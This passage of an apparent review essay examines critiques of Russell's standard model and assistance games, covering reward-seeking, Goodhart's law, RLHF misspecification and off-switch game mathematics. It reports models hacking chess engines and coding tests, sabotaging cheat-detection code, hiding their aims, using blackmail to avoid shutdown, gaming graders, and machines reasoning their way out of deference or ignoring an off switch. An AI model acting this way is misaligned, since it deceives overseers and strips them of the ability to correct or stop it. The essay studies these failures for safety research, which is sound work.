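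They applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. The later version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the method, they tested an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model.

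These results count against the idea that reward only instills habits, because the models' behavior changed with their beliefs about what earns reward. They don't refute Turner's main claim, since a model might satisfy the grader to protect some other goal, and the test can't distinguish that from pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. The original argument assumed that a network has no information about reward early in training, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

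Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more general argument. They give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. Formally, the trained model would have to be among the best of all possible functions, as measured by the objective on the situations it will meet in the real world. They split its shortfall into three errors:

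total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

Suppose software identifies insects in photographs. The best possible rule gets 2% of real photographs wrong, and the best rule that a network of this size can represent gets 3% wrong, so the approximation error is 1 point. The network that does best on the training photographs gets 6% of real ones wrong, which adds an estimation error of 3 points. Training stops early at a network that gets 7% wrong, which adds an optimization error of 1 point. The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, and Maier and colleagues argue that all three are above zero in practice.

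On its own, this shows less than it may seem to, because a chess program that sometimes blunders falls short of its objective without pursuing another one. Estimation error is more worrying, because limited data can teach a network a different rule altogether. For example, an insect classifier may learn to detect leaves instead of insects if most insects in its training photographs sit on leaves.

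Maier and colleagues still conclude that pushing optimization too far is dangerous, because the errors of training add to the errors of specification. They rely on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When developers choose the highest-scoring of many candidate models, the winner may be very good, or its score may be very wrong. If huge scoring errors are more common than outstanding models, choosing more strictly makes things worse. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for particular families of probability distributions. Nobody can measure the distribution of errors for human preferences, so Maier and colleagues are making a judgment when they call the bad case a plausible default.

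The objection therefore suggests that Russell's diagnosis is incomplete, but not that it is too pessimistic. Russell holds that people supply the dangerous objectives, but the coin agent acquired a goal that nobody gave it, and a better objective wouldn't have helped. Russell accepts part of this and has said that many trained agents contain no representation of their objective. In his Senate testimony, reproduced in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he said that the internal principles of large language models are unknown and that this has severe consequences for safety. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people know what objective they have put into the machine.

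### Chatbots that understand what people mean

Some critics argue that the King Midas problem belongs mostly to the period before 2022. When Russell wrote *Human Compatible*, programmers had no general way to give a machine common sense about what people mean. They had to turn a word such as "happiness" into a formula, and any formula left something out. Language models have learned from vast amounts of text how people use such words. They can usually tell which of several readings a person intends, and they can ask when they are unsure. For example, a chatbot asked to shorten a cover letter doesn't return a blank page. Developers can also write the principles they want a model to follow in plain English and train the model on them.

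Ouyang and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) is good evidence for the change. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Feedback from people made the model do what users wanted, which greater size alone had not done.

Even those who stress the progress accept that it has limits. Users can trick models into ignoring their training, and good behavior in familiar situations doesn't always carry over to new ones. Someone also still has to choose a model's values, and a short conversation is an easier test of them than a job that lasts for days.

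Russell has a better reply, that his argument doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anyone. The god who granted Midas's wish could have known that the king would want to eat. A machine that maximizes a stated objective can use its knowledge of what people meant to predict their behavior, but that knowledge gives it no reason to do what they meant. Maier and colleagues cite tests in which researchers told models to win against a chess engine. Once OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. These models can explain the rules of chess, so they are unlikely to have thought that the researchers wanted this.

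In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2026) still applies the Midas story to careless prompts, warning of disastrous results when people give them to an advanced AI. Recent tests point to other failures too. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on frontier models from six companies and sorted the failures it studied into two kinds. In harmful compliance, a model follows a request that is itself harmful, and in agentic misalignment, it acts on motivations of its own. Neither requires the model to misread an innocent request. The researchers were looking for misconduct, so their categories can't show how common misreadings are, but a model that understands language can clearly still misbehave.

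### Where language-model training fits

Whether Russell's description applies to language models depends on the stage of training.

Training a language model begins with imitating text. The network assigns a probability p to each possible next word, and developers minimize the average of −log p for the words that actually follow. The loss is about 1.39 if the network gives the right word a probability of 1/4, and 0.69 if it gives it 1/2. The training run fits the standard model because people fixed this objective in advance, as Wald's statisticians chose a loss. But the finished network fits the model poorly, because it produces likely text and nothing in the objective rewards it for changing the world to make text easier to predict.

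Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train the model to score well on a reward function learned from people's ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward r so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. In the basic version, the developers then freeze r and adjust the language model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. This partly follows Russell's proposal, because the reward comes from human behavior. But once r is frozen, training optimizes it as if it were the true objective and doesn't reward the model for finding out where the raters were mistaken.

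Fixed rewards can fail systematically. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that rewards often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it, and show in a simple example that even a slight mixture can cause severe misalignment. Suppose raters want accurate answers and like citations because they usually indicate accuracy. If the learned reward is accuracy plus 0.1 for each citation, an answer with accuracy 10 and two citations scores 10.2, while a poor answer with accuracy 2 and a hundred irrelevant citations scores 12. The error does little harm when answers have two or three citations, but it dominates the score once the model learns to add many more.

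Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. For example, a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. This is a very pure example of the standard model, since the tests stand in for everything the developers want from the program. Maier and colleagues add that the successive training stages have partly conflicting objectives, so developers can't identify any single one as the objective of the finished model.

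MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) shows what can happen at this last stage. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, taught a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in evaluations unrelated to passing coding tests. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers.

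The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misconduct fell by 75–90%.

The first result is what Russell would expect. The developers wanted working programs, the reward measured passing tests, and the model exploited the difference. The second result is harder for his account to explain. The reward and the exploit stayed the same, yet one line of text largely determined whether the model also engaged in sabotage. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. If so, to predict what kind of model they will get, developers have to consider what the model learns about itself from being rewarded, as well as the objective.

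### Russell's replies since 2023

Russell's own criticism of language models starts with his claim that imitation learning is not alignment. In a 2023 talk, published as a transcript on the blog New Savanna (2023), he distinguished goals that satisfy everyone no matter who achieves them from "indexical" goals, which depend on who has them, such as wanting to drink coffee or rule the universe. People have many indexical goals, and he argued that a machine that acquires them by imitating people becomes more dangerous as it grows more capable.

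This considerably extends the original diagnosis, which blamed badly stated objectives, to cover dangerous goals that nobody stated. It is also a reply to those who find the humanlike values of language models reassuring, since human values include ambition and self-preservation. The evidence that models acquire such goals by imitation is less clear. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those models could have acquired a humanlike goal of survival from their training text, or, like the coffee robot, they could have been avoiding shutdown in order to finish their task.

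In October 2026 Russell discussed the standard model again in an interview with the news site The Information. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, gives more of his argument. Russell said the standard model worked in the laboratory because a robot that can only move around a building and greet visitors has few ways to do harm. He said the King Midas problem becomes serious when a powerful system operates in the real world, where it can do harm in many ways.

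Russell also regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He thought it also leads them to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run. He had already objected to a related misreading in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, saying that nobody he knows in the field expects to install a single universal set of values.

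The regret is consistent with Russell's proposal, in which the machine keeps learning what people want. But it doesn't resolve the objection from critics who distinguish learned goals from training objectives. Nobody at OpenAI asked for a deceptive model. Training may have rewarded deception by mistake, which would fit the King Midas story, or the model may have learned to deceive in some other way. Russell's restatement covers only the first possibility.

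In the same interview, Russell criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they do with airliners. Certification has the advantage of testing the finished model, whatever caused its faults. But a model that adapts its behavior to what it predicts the grader will reward may pass such a test without being safe. Højmark and colleagues expect such models to become more common as companies do more reinforcement learning.

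## Critics who dispute the remedy

A machine in an assistance game still has a fixed objective, to satisfy a person's preferences, so some critics conclude that Russell has kept the standard model and only changed the objective. Others accept that such a machine would behave differently at first, but doubt that it would keep deferring to people as it learned, or that preferences are the right thing for it to serve.

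### The same problem one step removed

The mathematics partly supports the charge that little has changed. Once designers assume a fixed rule for how the human behaves, the machine can treat the human as part of its environment and what the human wants, θ, as a hidden fact about it. The game then reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, an ordinary problem in which a single agent maximizes its expected reward without seeing everything that affects it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Shah and colleagues (2020). Choosing antibiotics without knowing which bacterium a patient has is a problem of the same form.

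Russell answers that information about preferences continues to flow between humans and machines. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* presents this coupling as crucial. The critics are right about the form of the problem, but the reduction preserves the coupling, so the machine still behaves differently.

Designers now supply a prior over possible preferences and a rule, P(a_H | θ), for how people act on them, instead of a reward. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that this only moves the problem up a level, since someone must now get the rule right the first time. Russell replied, in Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), that someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing down an algorithm and proving it correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Russell's approach,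 agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that nobody knows one that works. The analogy is also weak because mathematicians can check a square root by squaring it, while there is no comparable check on an inferred preference.

### A human who makes mistakes

In the basic off-switch game, a robot does best to let a human decide on an action worth +10 or −10, because the human always knows which it is. Suppose instead that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, and that the robot thinks the action is good with probability p. Deferring gains 10 when the human allows a good action and loses 10 when the human allows a bad one by mistake:

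10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). If p is at least one half, acting is no worse than switching off, so the robot defers only while p − e ≥ 2p − 1, or

e ≤ 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence, p | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
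| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

When the human refuses an action, either the action is bad or the human is mistaken. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the more likely it seems to the robot that the human is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found this trade-off for one model of human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended it to any beliefs the robot may hold and to humans whose error rates differ for good and bad actions.

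Whether a robot should defer to a human depends on the stakes as well as on the robot's confidence. Wängberg and colleagues' formula accounts for this, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example. A robot is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. It expects booking to bring an average gain of 45 if she would and an average loss of 5 if she wouldn't. Booking at once is therefore worth 40, and deferring to an Alice who never errs is worth 40.5. If the answer the robot gets is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. The answer might be wrong because the robot mishears Alice, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

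Higher potential losses have the opposite effect. If the bad outcome in the first example meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, a robot with 95% confidence would still defer to a human with an error rate of about 34%. A machine that correctly recognizes the risk of a disaster therefore has a strong reason to ask. Neth is more worried about a machine with the wrong expectations. Russell wanted to spare designers from specifying the correct reward, but when the human is fallible, the robot's deference depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to get right. The robot still has reason to listen, but that doesn't help much. If Alice errs 2% of the time, the robot loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

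### Fully updated deference

As a robot becomes certain that its plans are good, its tolerance for human error falls towards zero. *Updated deference*, an essay from Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more serious version, the "problem of fully updated deference", in which the machine resists shutdown before it has learned much.

Suppose a machine has three equally likely theories of what people want. Acting on the right one is worth 100 and acting on a wrong one is worth nothing, so guessing now is worth about 33 on average. If people switch the machine off, they will pursue their aims themselves, less efficiently, for a value of 60 whichever theory is right. Allowing the shutdown is therefore better than guessing. But a capable machine would foresee from the start that it could do better still by avoiding shutdown, watching people until it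 knows which theory is right, and then acting on it, for a value of 100.

The danger arises when all three theories are wrong, since people have little reason to object if one of them is right. Alexander imagines a machine that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the color. Once it learns which color they prefer, it has no reason to keep consulting them.

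Designers could try to make the machine believe that it can't learn which theory is right by watching people. The essay points out that this would also remove its reason to defer. The machine accepts shutdown only because it expects people to act on the right theory, and if they do, it can learn the theory from their behavior.

Russell told Alexander that the paperclip example misunderstands the proposal. He said a machine could be that certain of something that wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. Even if the prior left out people's true preferences, people would still probably do far better with the machine than without it, as long as the prior included preferences that gave them 99.9% of the same value. Russell added that observing can itself do harm. A machine that blocks a railway line while it observes can't be sure that people will allow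 this, so it has a reason to ask. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects the answers to be worth the trouble of asking, which can happen long before it is certain. In his view, any learning rule that people can now write down would settle on values far from human ones.

Alexander saw the crux as whether the machine can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. Russell's reply about the prior doesn't settle this, because what the machine learns also depends on P(a_H | θ). If someone checks their phone all through dinner and regrets it, a machine that treats every choice as nearly optimal will conclude that they prefer the phone to the company, and more such dinners will make it surer. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports a simulated case of this kind, with people who were still learning which options they liked.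 A robot that modeled their learning improved most people's results, but one that assumed they already knew what they liked could leave them worse off than no help.

### Errors in the machine

People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tested whether a machine of Russell's kind would obey one in that situation. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes that action regardless of what the human says, because both values are higher than the safe action's.

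The error does harm only when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases. The loss in each of those cases is 50, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so people would do better never to start the machine. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it.

Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down on command. The human can ask for the safe action first. A sound machine complies, which is worth 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky action and the human switches it off, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9. The benefit disappears if the faulty machine can bypass the point where the switch works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a sound machine shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward only makes up for what the machine loses by shutting down,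 the switch works when avoiding it leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails when avoiding it brings a slight gain.

Carey concludes that the theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The example shows that the theorem rules out by assumption the situation in which people most need the switch, though it can't show how often such errors would occur.

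### What the human doesn't know

Deference can also be the wrong choice when the machine has no faults and the human makes no mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this in a paper that Russell co-wrote. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the machine knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

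| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the machine instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

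If the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that smaller improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the two communicate in a limited way, sometimes make the best machine defer less. In these games the machine acts alone because that serves the person. However, someone who sees a machine go ahead without permission can't easily tell whether it has useful information or a sign error in its programming.

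Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a machine that learns from a person's imperfect comparisons, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter. They prove that if the person sometimes misjudges and the machine is certain of the person's tastes, deferring is never the best choice. Uncertainty makes deference possible but doesn't guarantee it. If communication carries a penalty, a machine that is certain won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. These results support Russell's principle that machines should be uncertain about preferences, but count against building such machines from neural networks that give a best guess without a measure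 of uncertainty.

Neth questions two further assumptions behind the theorem. The first is that the machine maximizes expected utility. A machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid free information because it could be misleading. The second is that the machine is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which computers cannot follow exactly in many large problems. A machine that assigns some probability to updating incorrectly can also have good reason to reject information.

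Neth argues that attempts to prove machines will be beneficial face a dilemma. Guarantees based on strong assumptions may not apply to real machines, and weakening the assumptions makes the results apply widely but prove little. This is a stronger objection to the word "provably" than to the approach itself, since a machine that usually defers to humans is still safer than one with no reason to defer. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume failures will be rare.

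### Whether preferences are the right target

The critics discussed so far assume that people have preferences a machine could learn. Russell's definition also requires that people can compare any two possible futures, but someone choosing between medicine and music may rank neither career above the other. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for doctors would decide the choice, and often it doesn't.

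Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes this a general objection, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this view, values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for a moderator to use when balancing free expression against users' safety. An assistance game assumes that a utility function exists and estimates it. Spizzirri considers that assumption itself a moral commitment, and a false one. Keeping several objectives separate only delays the problem, since the machine must eventually choose one action.

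Berlin's view is influential but not proven, and a machine doesn't need perfect weights to avoid obvious disasters. Spizzirri also says the trap lies in "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the people it governs. An assistance game escapes part of this criticism because its estimate of θ keeps changing, but it still assumes that some θ exists.

The possibility that people can't compare some options also affects the off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between options they can't compare, and who may choose at random and reverse the choice the next day. A machine that assumes one option in every pair is better will treat this as error, and a machine that expects errors has less reason to defer, as the hotel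 example showed. RLHF has the same weakness when raters have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say they can't choose.

For shutdown, they propose lexical priority. The machine first compares actions by whether they obey a shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can justify disobedience. This would avoid the trade-offs in the off-switch game, but designers would again be fixing one part of the objective in advance. Carey's difficulty would also remain, since a programmer could make a mistake in the priority rule.

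Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, object that people sometimes want things that are pointless or wrong. They welcome Russell's move away from machines that only find efficient means to given ends, but think he should have gone further. They argue that an intelligent machine should ask what there is good reason to do, which may differ from what people prefer. But people disagree about good reasons at least as much as about what they want. A machine that trusted its own judgment of good ends could also have more grounds to overrule the person who can switch it off.

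### Building houses in Minecraft

Another doubt about assistance games was practical, because until recently researchers had solved only toy versions with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, tried a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a world like the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

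A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as a chess program does. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the house on average and placed or broke blocks 200 times. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8%, the simulated person placed or broke blocks 158 times, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

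The choice of simulated person also mattered, because models that treated people as nearly perfect builders predicted real players' actions badly. This is further evidence that P(a_H | θ) is a hard part of the problem. For the rest of their work, Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded over 18 sessions.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real participants, who built the same house alone and with different helpers. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. They were impressed that the assistant often removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two. The assistant treated a correction as evidence about the whole plan,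 which is the flow of information Russell describes. The researchers did not compare it with a program trained by full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task.

The result shows that assistance games needn't be hopelessly difficult to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, adds theoretical support with the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games of this kind. But the Minecraft assistant had no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether it would disable one. Each participant could see the plan, so they knew exactly what they wanted and had no reason to change their mind. Nobody else had a stake in the house, and the researchers could write down the scoring rule because a block is either in the right place or not.

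One variant hints at a problem that could arise in messier settings. The researchers rewarded an assistant only for its own blocks and warned that it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games to train language models next. One model would play a user with a task in mind, and the assistant would have to discover the task through conversation. Another model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. This would give the assistant an incentive to ask questions and less incentive to flatter the user, because the user's approval would no longer be the reward. The assistant would still have an incentive to exploit any mistakes the judge made.
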